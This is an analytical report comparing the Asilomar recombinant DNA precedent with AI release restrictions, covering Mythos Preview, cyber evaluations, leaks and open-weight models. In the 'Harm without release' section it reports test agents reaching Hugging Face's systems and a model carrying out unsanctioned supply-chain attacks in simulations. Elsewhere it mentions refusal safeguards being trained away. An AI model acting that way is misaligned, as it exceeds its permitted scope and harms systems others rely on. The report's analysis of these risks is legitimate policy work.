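The 1974 moratorium did not meet all five conditions. Its signatories did not know how serious the harm would be, and they hoped to contain it. Stanford filed for a patent while the moratorium was in force. The conditions may matter more for abandoning a line of research than for a seven-month pause. AI clearly fails the conditions on commercial money and state rivalry, so it is a much less promising candidate for a permanent halt than mirror life, which nobody had yet created.

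### Money and enforcement

AI developers have no common funder like NIH, which could refuse money to anyone who ignored its Guidelines. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. It warns that competition can undermine self-regulation, as when Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max aircraft.

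Berg doubted that his model would work in such conditions. In 2008, in a passage that Blue and Hogan quote, he urged publicly funded scientists to agree with the wider public on regulation as early as possible. He wrote that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". According to Grace, the astronomer Martin Rees also suspected that competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary consensus harder to reach today.

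The conduct of biotechnology companies gives some reason to be less pessimistic. Grace found that they followed the NIH Guidelines more rigorously than most universities, although they were not required to. They had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. But the Guidelines let those companies develop and sell their products, whereas an AI company that withholds a model may have to keep a finished product off the market while a competitor sells something similar.

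Fear of lawsuits can encourage caution without any agreement between rivals. On the last night of Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained the legal consequences that scientists and their institutions might face if the research harmed anyone. Grace reports that his talk frightened the audience and made them more willing to produce recommendations the next day. AI companies have assets worth suing for, so liability could influence them too, at least where a victim can trace the harm to a particular model.

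Restricting chip sales could also substitute for NIH's control of grants, since companies need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train the largest models and governments can limit who buys them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan that includes strict limits on chip exports, along with independent safety reviewers inside companies, shared standards among democracies and eventually a global agreement. Chip makers and cloud companies would be less reliable enforcers than a public funder, since they earn money when customers train more models. In 2019 Google supplied the computing for several rivals to GPT-2.

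Governments can enforce a restriction, as the United States did when its order took Fable 5 offline. But President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, so nobody can count on governments to use that power to support a general norm of restraint.

### Testing the danger

The signatories of the 1974 letter could not look up how dangerous their organisms would be, and making them to find out might have caused the harm. The best-known risk experiment, which used a mouse tumour virus, required the strictest containment, and its results appeared five years after the letter.

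An AI developer can learn much more about a model's risks before releasing it than the biologists could about their experiments beforehand. Anthropic's Firefox test, for example, measured a dangerous ability without putting up-to-date browsers at risk. A developer that withholds a model today without testing it, or without describing the results, cannot claim, as the biologists could, that the evidence did not exist.

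These tests measure what a model can do, but developers still have to infer how much harm it would cause. That inference depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what other tools they have and how quickly defenders respond. NIH's virologists could give mice the bacteria and see whether the animals became infected, but it would be unacceptable to give criminals a model to see what they do with it.

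### Rule by insiders

The people who understand a new technology best often have the most to gain from it. Harold Green, a law professor, recalls in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of only five non-scientists invited to the Asilomar meeting. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) that the meeting narrowed the question to the risks scientists knew best, which left everyone else to defer to them.

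Participants spent little or no time on who would own the technology, whether farmers should plant modified crops, or who could afford the resulting drugs. Several of these questions later caused bitter disputes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) concedes that self-regulation may protect scientists' autonomy in the short run, but argues that it has ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

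The critics have stronger evidence about who was missing from the 1975 meeting than about the effects of their absence. They cannot show that a broader meeting would have prevented the later conflict over modified crops. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha also write that the discussion ignored the difference between laboratory and industrial scale. This overstates how narrow it was, because participants agreed on the ten-litre limit.

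Grace gives evidence that a still smaller group controlled the outcome. The organisers expected no consensus, so they planned to present their statement without a vote and held one only when participants insisted. They edited the text again afterwards and declined to publish a dissenting working group's view at length. Boyer later called the meeting "a nightmare", and Stanley N. Cohen said that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so. Both men disliked the restrictions, so they are not neutral witnesses. Watson and Lederberg did dissent openly, but less famous scientists may not have felt as free to do so.

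Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists also tended to think their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, who had phoned Berg to object to the SV40 experiment, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been at stake. This is a reason to be cautious about a company's assessment of its own model. However, a company may be tempted to err in either direction, since it can profit from describing a model as safe enough to sell or as too powerful for ordinary customers.

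Blue and Hogan apply the criticism to the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. They argue that publicly funded scientists led the original meeting, while people and institutions with financial interests in AI organised the later one. The 2017 conference was invitation-only and left out prominent critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. Blue and Hogan also object that its principles focused on speculative future dangers and neglected existing harms, including surveillance and discrimination.

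Anthropic had working exploits to show, so their complaint about speculation applies less to the restrictions of 2026. Their complaint about private control applies more to those restrictions than to Asilomar. The 1975 conference brought together scientists from many laboratories, who debated in front of journalists and voted. Anthropic alone chose the terms and the first users of Mythos Preview. Its best defense is that it was deciding about its own product, whereas the biologists were proposing rules for everyone. That defense is weaker once hospitals and governments depend on the company's choice of whom to protect.

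### The defence of expert rules

Defenders of Asilomar can point out that participants took four days to replace most of the moratorium with a graded set of precautions. Berg and Baltimore told Grace that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. Researchers preferred guidelines to legislation because they could relax guidelines as the risks came to look smaller.

The later history supports only part of this defence. NIH took another sixteen months to issue its Guidelines and thirty more to put the first revision into effect. It granted the largest exemptions in 1981, after adding members from outside science to its advisory committee. These members evidently did not prevent the rules from loosening, and may have made the changes easier for the public to accept.

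Ordinary citizens were not especially slow either. In June 1976, on the evening NIH announced the Guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether to allow recombinant DNA research in the city. Cambridge then set up a review board of residents. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) lists a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor among its members. The board met in public twice a week that autumn, heard scientists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and organised debates on rival safety proposals. If the board failed to agree on acceptable rules, the city might ban the research completely.

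The city council adopted an ordinance in February 1977, about eight months after the hearing. Observer calls the board's safeguards strikingly similar to those of Asilomar, while Aidinoff and Kaiser stress that residents went beyond the federal rules by demanding a local biohazards committee and regular inspections. Both can be right, because the board accepted the general approach and added to it. The board also saved time by starting from NIH's text. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so public rules did not drive the industry away. But this does not show that the rules created it, because the city's universities would have attracted companies anyway.

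A citizens' board could not examine every unrepaired software flaw without spreading dangerous details. It could consider who should receive a restricted model first and what evidence should end the restriction, since engineers have no special authority on those questions. Experts could still judge what the model can do. But it may be hard to keep the policy questions separate from the technical ones. In the Los Angeles Times' *DNA scientists once halted their own apocalyptic research* (2023), a journalist who covered Asilomar recalls that people soon used fairly specific warnings about both DNA and AI to express much wider political and social fears.

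Rules written by experts can also serve as a first draft for public authorities. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts the original statement with the 27 "entreaties" from the anniversary meeting, each of which needed the support of only 10 per cent of participants. The scientists of 1975 promised to restrain themselves, and NIH could turn their promise into rules. The entreaties are requests for other people to act, so they contain no commitment that a regulator could adopt. By this standard, a company that states in advance when it will restrict a model and when it will lift the restriction does more for future regulation than one that only announces a restriction.

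### Which inferences survive?

The comparison supports asking developers for a brief, narrow delay before there is proof of harm. Scientists in many countries accepted such a request in 1974, although it delayed their work and many could have ignored it. They agreed to wait for a meeting already planned for the following year, so their example gives much less support to a restriction with no review date.

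The recombinant DNA precedent also supports matching precautions to particular abilities and users. A developer that blocks help with exploits but allows ordinary programming follows the same reasoning as the biologists who required air locks for some experiments and laboratory coats for others.

The absence of a recombinant DNA disaster does not show that withholding AI models prevents harm, because the organisms may have been harmless anyway. Nor does it support critics of restriction who say that fears about AI are exaggerated, because the safety of a laboratory strain of *E. coli* is not evidence about software that can break into computers.

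The biologists' compliance gives little reason to expect competing companies to wait for one another without outside pressure. A company that restricts a model on its own also cannot claim the authority of Asilomar, where scientists from rival laboratories argued over the rules and voted on them.

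## Does restricting a release make anyone safer?

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which probably gave defenders a few months to repair software before criminals could get a similar model. But most of the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects still had no known fix in November 2026, and nobody has measured how many attacks the restriction prevented.

### A worked example

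Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer can release a finished model now or test it for three months first. Each month of release is worth 10 units to users. Release also carries a 5 per cent chance of a harm equal to 1,000 units, so the expected harm is 50 units. Testing would catch the danger 80 per cent of the time, and the developer could then prevent the harm. Waiting therefore loses users 30 units of benefit but reduces the expected harm by 40, a net gain of 10.

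Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival releases an equivalent model during those months, and that the same harm follows. Waiting would then prevent nothing half the time, so its expected benefit falls to 20 and it is no longer worthwhile.

| Invented case | Expected saving | Cost of waiting | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| 50 per cent chance of a rival's release | 20 | 30 | −10 |
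| The same rival, but the harm costs 2,000 | 40 | 30 | +10 |

With the original numbers, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the chance of a rival's release exceeds 25 per cent. If the potential harm is large enough, though, a delay can be justified even when a rival will probably release its model in the meantime.

The example counts the full 30 as lost whether or not the rival releases its model. That is reasonable for a developer that loses sales, but the public might get the same benefits from the rival. If the rival released on the first day, the public's expected loss would be 15, which is less than the saving of 20. Waiting would then be worthwhile for the public but not for the developer.

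A delay can also prevent harm without any testing, by giving defenders time to repair their software. For Mythos Preview, the 80 per cent would be the share of the harm that those repairs prevent.

### How large was the danger?

The likelihood and severity of harm are the hardest quantities to estimate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

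The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Most known software flaws never lead to an attack. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) noted in November that of the roughly 95,000 flaws given official identifiers in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. These figures leave out flaws that attackers find and keep secret. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), a suspected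 Chinese espionage group had been using a flaw in VMware's vCenter software since at least early September, more than two months before a fix existed.

Sceptics also point to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched in the same month as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It matched Mythos Preview on several cybersecurity tests, and no catastrophe followed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) replies that some of those tests used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others were so easy that they could not distinguish the two models. GPT-5.5's uneventful launch is some evidence against an immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had released the stronger version of Mythos Preview to everyone.

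### How long before others catch up?

On "The Last Ones", GPT-5.5 had already closed the gap with the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, but not with the newer version AISI received later. GPT-5.5 and the first version each succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

With only ten attempts each, the difference between six and three could easily be luck, but other results suggest it was real. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that the version Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of the existing trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. That implies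 a lead of four or five months, with wide margins of error.

In its accounts of these tests, AISI does not say whether the developers' safeguards were on, so the models may have done more for AISI than GPT-5.5 would do for a criminal with an ordinary account. A rival's launch defeats a restriction only if attackers can use the rival model's dangerous abilities. If GPT-5.5 was well protected, Anthropic's delay might still have had much of its benefit.

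Safeguards offer much less protection once a developer publishes a model's weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The estimate is based mainly on GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On tests of separate skills, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

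AISI calls this lag "preparation time" for defenders. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. The lag happens to match the four to seven months that Shevlane estimated for GPT-2. But AISI warns that its figure can't be used to predict whether open-weight developers will match the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

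Later evidence suggests this jump may be harder to copy. AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. It beat GLM-5.2 at attacking computer systems but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to write exploits. The safeguards on the earlier open-weight models had been little better. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again.

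Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can also run it cheaply. AISI calculated that one full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing's partners repaired their own software quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which helps run many large websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic reported in its May update that several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

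Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. On a public dashboard, Anthropic keeps a running count for each stage, from the candidate flaws its models find to the fixes maintainers release. Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the first figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
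|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 6 per cent of the reported flaws by May and 12 per cent by November. In May Anthropic could reasonably argue that it was too early to judge, because most reports were still within the usual 90 days. That argument was weaker by November, because Anthropic's 135-day limit for publishing details had passed on 4 October for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 known fixes were for those first 1,596 reports, more than 960 of the reports had no known fix after the limit. Some of these may not have been real flaws, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports without an independent check, and maintainers may have repaired others without announcing it.

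Anthropic says human effort is the bottleneck. A serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009. The company had also sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. Maintainers get this information sooner but have to weed out the mistakes themselves.

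Checking reports of possible security flaws took considerable work and produced little for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). He found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as minor ones. Programmers had already checked curl unusually thoroughly, so other projects may have more to gain.

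Anthropic's models also seem to exaggerate how serious flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. The close agreement between the model and Anthropic's contractors in April was therefore probably a poor guide to the severity of the remaining flaws.

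Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, also found inconsistencies in Anthropic's published figures. In November he could find only 217 fixes in the company's ledger of flaws it has reported or plans to report, compared with 629 on its dashboard. More than a quarter of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates or withdrawn, which led him to question Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings were valid. Part of the difference arises because Anthropic counts a real flaw as valid even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. The share of useful new findings could therefore be much lower than the share of valid ones.

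The repairs also do not prove that Anthropic needed to withhold the model. Customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Epoch AI found that 21 major organisations published many more serious flaws in April and May than in 2025, but it could not separate the effect of a better model from the effect of the money spent on searching. If Anthropic's partners had spent as much on public models, they might have found many of the same flaws.

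Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits, though those models were already very good at finding flaws. This strengthens the case for the restriction, which kept a new ability from attackers while defenders outside the programme could still search their code with public models. But those defenders lacked Mythos Preview's greater accuracy, which would have saved time for people already overwhelmed by bad reports.

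### From a patch to a safer computer

A fix protects nobody until users install it, and Anthropic's dashboard does not measure installation. Microsoft's November update contained nearly 1,100 security fixes, whereas Hackaday puts the average for 2025 at around 100 a month. Security teams have to test and install many more changes than before, often on systems they cannot easily interrupt.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Help Net Security reports that Google found at least one operation in which an AI agent turned a newly released patch into a working attack with no human involved. So by November, restrictions on the strongest models had not kept this ability from attackers. A large repair programme may increase the danger for people who are slow to update, because each fix reveals a flaw their software still has.

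Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install AI-written security patches before its engineers have finished checking them. Customers can fix flaws sooner but risk breaking something else. The makers of OpenSSH, a program for connecting securely to other computers, now release fixes more often because different researchers keep discovering the same flaws after AI tools have found them.

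Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. If other researchers can find a flaw independently, attackers may be able to as well, even without access to Mythos Preview. This makes it risky to keep a known flaw private while it waits for review.

The share of harm prevented could be higher than these repair rates, because partners fixed some of the most widely used software, or lower, because an attacker may need only one serious flaw on a neglected machine. It would therefore be wrong to use the rates directly as that share in the worked example.

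### Leaks

A leak can undermine a restriction just as a rival's release can. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also used information from an earlier breach at Mercor, which supplies AI training data, to guess where the model was online.

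The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but still had access to it about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems, and that the users got in through a contractor's computing environment.

David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at partner organisations probably had access, so a leak was almost inevitable. He also argued that if an online chat group could get in, China must already have done so. The first point is persuasive, but the second is speculation, because one group's success does not show that a particular government also got in.

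In the worked example, a leak is equivalent to a rival's release only if it gives the model to people who would cause the same harm. The known leak was much smaller. The users could send requests to Mythos Preview, but there is no report that they obtained its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off. Adding partners makes the selection fairer and helps more defenders, but it also gives more people a chance to misuse or share their access.

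### Harm without release

A model can also do harm before its release, during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested reached Hugging Face's computer systems.

Independent testers face the same problem. AISI has published an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its routine cyber evaluations. In September, AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often in simulations than previous OpenAI models did. The simulated attacks harmed nobody, but they suggest why a test environment needs strong barriers.

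Testing can therefore cause harm that the worked example left out. If three months of tests carried a 1 per cent chance of causing the same harm of 1,000, the expected harm would be 10, enough to cancel the original gain from waiting. Immediate release would not avoid this risk, since customers would then run the same untested agents, probably with less supervision. The risk is a reason to test inside better barriers. AISI announced security changes to its evaluations in October and acknowledged that more work remained.

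### What outside researchers lose

When a company restricts a model, most independent researchers cannot check the company's claims about its abilities or safety. Some people compared GPT-5.5 with the weaker version of Mythos Preview and concluded that the two were about equal. Researchers with access to the version Glasswing partners were using could have repeated the tests and corrected the mistake sooner. Epoch AI had to read some of its scores off published graphs, and could not confirm further details of a test run by XBOW, a security company with access to the model.

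In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on his security blog, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details of its findings and expects people to trust it. He also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's review partly supports him on finding flaws, but indicates that the model was an advance at exploiting them. If more researchers had access to the model, they could settle much of this disagreement by testing several models on the same code with the same budget.

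Companies can meet part of the objection by giving vetted researchers access. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview are the best example. AISI published the model's successes and its failures, including that the first version could not complete "Cooling Tower", and explained why its simulations were easier than real attacks. Anthropic also supports the development of tests for AI models through its External Researcher Access Program, and security researchers can apply to its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic supported two newer tests of exploit writing, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which helped Epoch AI distinguish Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5.

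But the company still decides which researchers get access, and it may be less willing to admit a critic than a partner. Vetting also takes time, so even approved researchers may start work after the company has made its most important decisions about release. A government institute has enough standing to negotiate early access, but a graduate student with a good idea usually does not.

API access also cannot support every kind of research. AISI notes that some safety work, including its own team's research on making models more transparent, requires a model's weights. A developer could let such researchers work on its premises, or give them copies of the weights and accept a greater risk of a leak.

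## Have AI release restrictions outlasted the risks that first justified them?

At least one restriction has outlasted the risks that first justified it. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private in 2020, partly to prevent misuse, and still had not published them in August 2025, when it released the weights of much stronger models. But restrictions that brought developers no commercial benefit mostly ended or loosened between 2019 and 2025, sometimes before anyone had shown that the danger was small. In 2026, companies restricted individual models more tightly while weakening some of their general promises.

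### A test for persistence

A restriction has outlasted its risk if a developer introduced it because of a particular danger and keeps it even though people now judge that danger to be small. An old restriction on a model that is still dangerous does not qualify.

Companies seldom announce that they worried too much about a danger, so their conduct is often better evidence of what they now think of it. A developer that publishes a strong model almost certainly does not believe that a weaker model of the same kind is too dangerous to publish.

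Restrictions in the sciences have lapsed, loosened, stayed for a new reason or become law. Secrecy about botulinum "type H" lapsed after tests showed that an antitoxin worked. NIH loosened its recombinant DNA Guidelines, which are still in force but exempt most of the work, and its advisory committee turned to gene therapy. Physicists' voluntary silence about fission became a law with criminal penalties. The danger in that case was real, so the law did not outlive its reason.

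### What researchers expected to share in 2019

Most AI researchers surveyed in 2019 did not think they always had to publish a trained model. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. They contacted the researchers in September and October 2019, shortly before OpenAI published the full GPT-2.

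Eighty-four per cent of those who answered said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. Respondents generally wanted to encourage the sharing of models, code and data without requiring it. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it, although only 20 per cent agreed strongly.

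A person can support such a discussion and still expect it to end in publication, so the 59 per cent did not necessarily approve of what OpenAI had done. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and company researchers on what people should share. The survey therefore suggests that a company that kept its weights private in 2020 was departing from common practice, but not from what most researchers considered a duty.

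### GPT-3 and the API

OpenAI announced its API in June 2020, with GPT-3 as the first model available through it. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research. Few organisations could run such large models, so an API would let smaller businesses use them. And the company could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access.

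At first OpenAI gave access only to customers it had approved. Before an application could go live, the company asked how risky it was, who would use it and how the customer would prevent misuse. OpenAI was especially wary of open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text from any request. It also promised to cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns.

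OpenAI loosened these limits on users within three years. By March 2023 it was selling subscribers access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT, an open-ended application of the kind that had worried it. *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* (Kahn, 2023) reports that the company now relied on the model's safety training, its terms of use and its monitoring. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, admitted that the model was flawed but thought these measures were good enough to go ahead. The company had found a way to manage misuse while serving many more customers, but it had not found that misuse was unlikely.

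OpenAI continued to withhold GPT-3's weights. In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained the model, Shevlane could find no published equivalent. Training GPT-3 had taken over 100 times as much computing as GPT-2, which kept most potential imitators from building a similar model. But by the end of 2022, according to Solaiman's survey, people could download two models of about the same size, Meta's OPT-175B and BigScience's BLOOM. After that, keeping GPT-3's weights private did little to prevent misuse.

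GPT-3 therefore meets the test better than any other model. Keeping its weights private probably does little harm, since hardly anyone needs an outdated model except researchers who study how such systems developed. With so little demand, OpenAI may have kept them private simply because nobody pressed it to release them.

### GPT-4's missing details

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's weights and also did not disclose the model's size, its training data or how many chips the company had used. The company cited competition and safety, but Sutskever told Kahn the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment". He expected safety to become a reason later, when models could easily do great harm.

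The safety argument for secrecy about GPT-4 was mostly about models that did not yet exist. That makes it hard to judge whether the secrecy has outlasted the risk, because there was no specific danger in 2023 that people could later find to be small. OpenAI had used a similar argument for GPT-2, when it wanted to establish a habit of caution before the stakes rose. But secrecy about GPT-4 directly protected a product, whereas withholding GPT-2 brought OpenAI no sales.

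A year later, in a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) wrote that even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky", and cited a study which found that GPT-4 added no significant risk of biological attack. The company still kept the weights of its leading models private.

OpenAI had a safety reason to offer its models only through an API, even if they posed no risk of catastrophe. Working with Microsoft, it had caught several state-backed groups using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks, and had disrupted their operations. If the groups had run their own copies of the models, the company would not have seen what they were doing. This is a real benefit of API access, but the same reasoning would justify keeping almost any useful model private forever, since somebody will always try to misuse it.

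### The leak of LLaMA

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers only. People at research institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations had to request access and accept a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that a week later a link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan. Users put copies on other sites, and Meta asked for the copies to be taken down.

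That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered an API instead. As an example of the danger, they noted that LLaMA would write a message asking for money while pretending to be someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. They also acknowledged that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field.

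A leak ended Meta's restriction on the first Llama model within a week, and Meta went on to release later Llama models openly. The case shows that a restriction can also end before its risk does, since the restriction lapsed without anyone having established that the danger was small. The senators could find no sign that Meta had seriously assessed the risk before the first release.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

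On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the models needed more safety tests, according to heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

Those tests were much more demanding than the ones OpenAI ran on GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what a skilled and well-funded attacker could do with the larger of the two models. They trained it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and then to do as well as possible at biology and hacking. The resulting model was generally weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" level in both areas. It was at most slightly better at biology than open-weight models from other developers. The researchers had not given those models the same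 extra training, so they probably underestimated them, and the real difference may have been smaller.

The study supports OpenAI's view that gpt-oss added little to the existing danger. But if developers judge each new model only by the danger it adds to what others have published, many small increases can add up to a large one, and the least cautious developer ends up setting the limit for everyone else. OpenAI had reasoned in much the same way about GPT-2 in May 2019.

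OpenAI thought it could publish gpt-oss after a favourable test, and *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) points to competition as the reason it wanted to do so in 2025. In January, after the success of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Altman had admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. When it released gpt-oss, OpenAI still kept the training data and the methods behind its best models secret. The analyst Dylan Patel observed that OpenAI had built gpt-oss from publicly known components, so rivals would learn no secrets from the design.

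### Did staged release disappear?

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that staged release "didn't catch on" after 2019. On this account, companies tested models, added safeguards and released them instead of withholding them, as with GPT-3, ChatGPT and Meta's open models. This lasted until Anthropic withheld a model in 2026.

Shevlane sees the API as a stronger form of what OpenAI had attempted with GPT-2. One employee described it to him as "some unfinished business from GPT-2". OpenAI could use an API to block spam while allowing translation, whereas withholding a version of GPT-2 had blocked both. Researchers could also study GPT-3 without receiving a copy they might leak.

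The two accounts mostly disagree about what staged release was. The Decoder is right that it did not become standard if it meant publishing the weights of larger and larger versions of a model. But the practice continued through the API if staged release meant keeping control of a model while learning how people used it. OpenAI planned to widen access to GPT-3 in steps, as Anthropic later did with Mythos Preview.

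Shevlane's account also explains why the safeguards could work. A company can rely on them instead of delaying release only if it keeps the model's weights private, because users who had the weights could train the safeguards away, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. So for closed models, companies had gone from delaying release to withholding the weights. LLaMA doesn't fit The Decoder's account well, because the senators complained that Meta had done little to stop the model from helping with crime.

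### Safety or profit?

The fate of each restriction depended more on whether it made money than on whether its danger had passed.

| Restriction | Did it help the developer commercially? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's weights | Not directly, as OpenAI had no commercial product | OpenAI published them after nine months |
| Approval of each use of GPT-3 | No, it limited sales | Loosened by 2023 |
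| GPT-3's weights | Yes, users had to go through the API | Still private in August 2025 |
| GPT-4's technical details | Yes, they would have helped rivals | OpenAI still guarded its best methods in August 2025 |
| LLaMA's weights | Probably not, as Meta's chief AI scientist thought openness was key to its commercial success | Leaked in a week, and later versions were open |

OpenAI's handling of the GPT-3 paper fits the same pattern. The senior employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron said the company had delayed the paper for months and deliberately made it dull, because staff worried it would encourage others to build ever more powerful systems. OpenAI published it in May 2020 without an announcement on its blog. A few weeks later, the company put finding customers ahead of a quiet release and launched the API. By late July, early users' demonstrations had made GPT-3 famous.

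The API began as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers. Staff then noticed that it might be good enough to sell, and they had a reason to show Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019, that the company could earn money. Shevlane acknowledges that protection against misuse may have been a bonus of a business strategy. Hosting a model also let OpenAI use feedback from ChatGPT's users to improve GPT-4.

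The sample is small, with only five restrictions at two companies, and a restriction motivated by profit can still improve safety. OpenAI, for example, caught hackers through its API. The pattern suggests only that safety reasons alone seldom kept a restriction in place for long.

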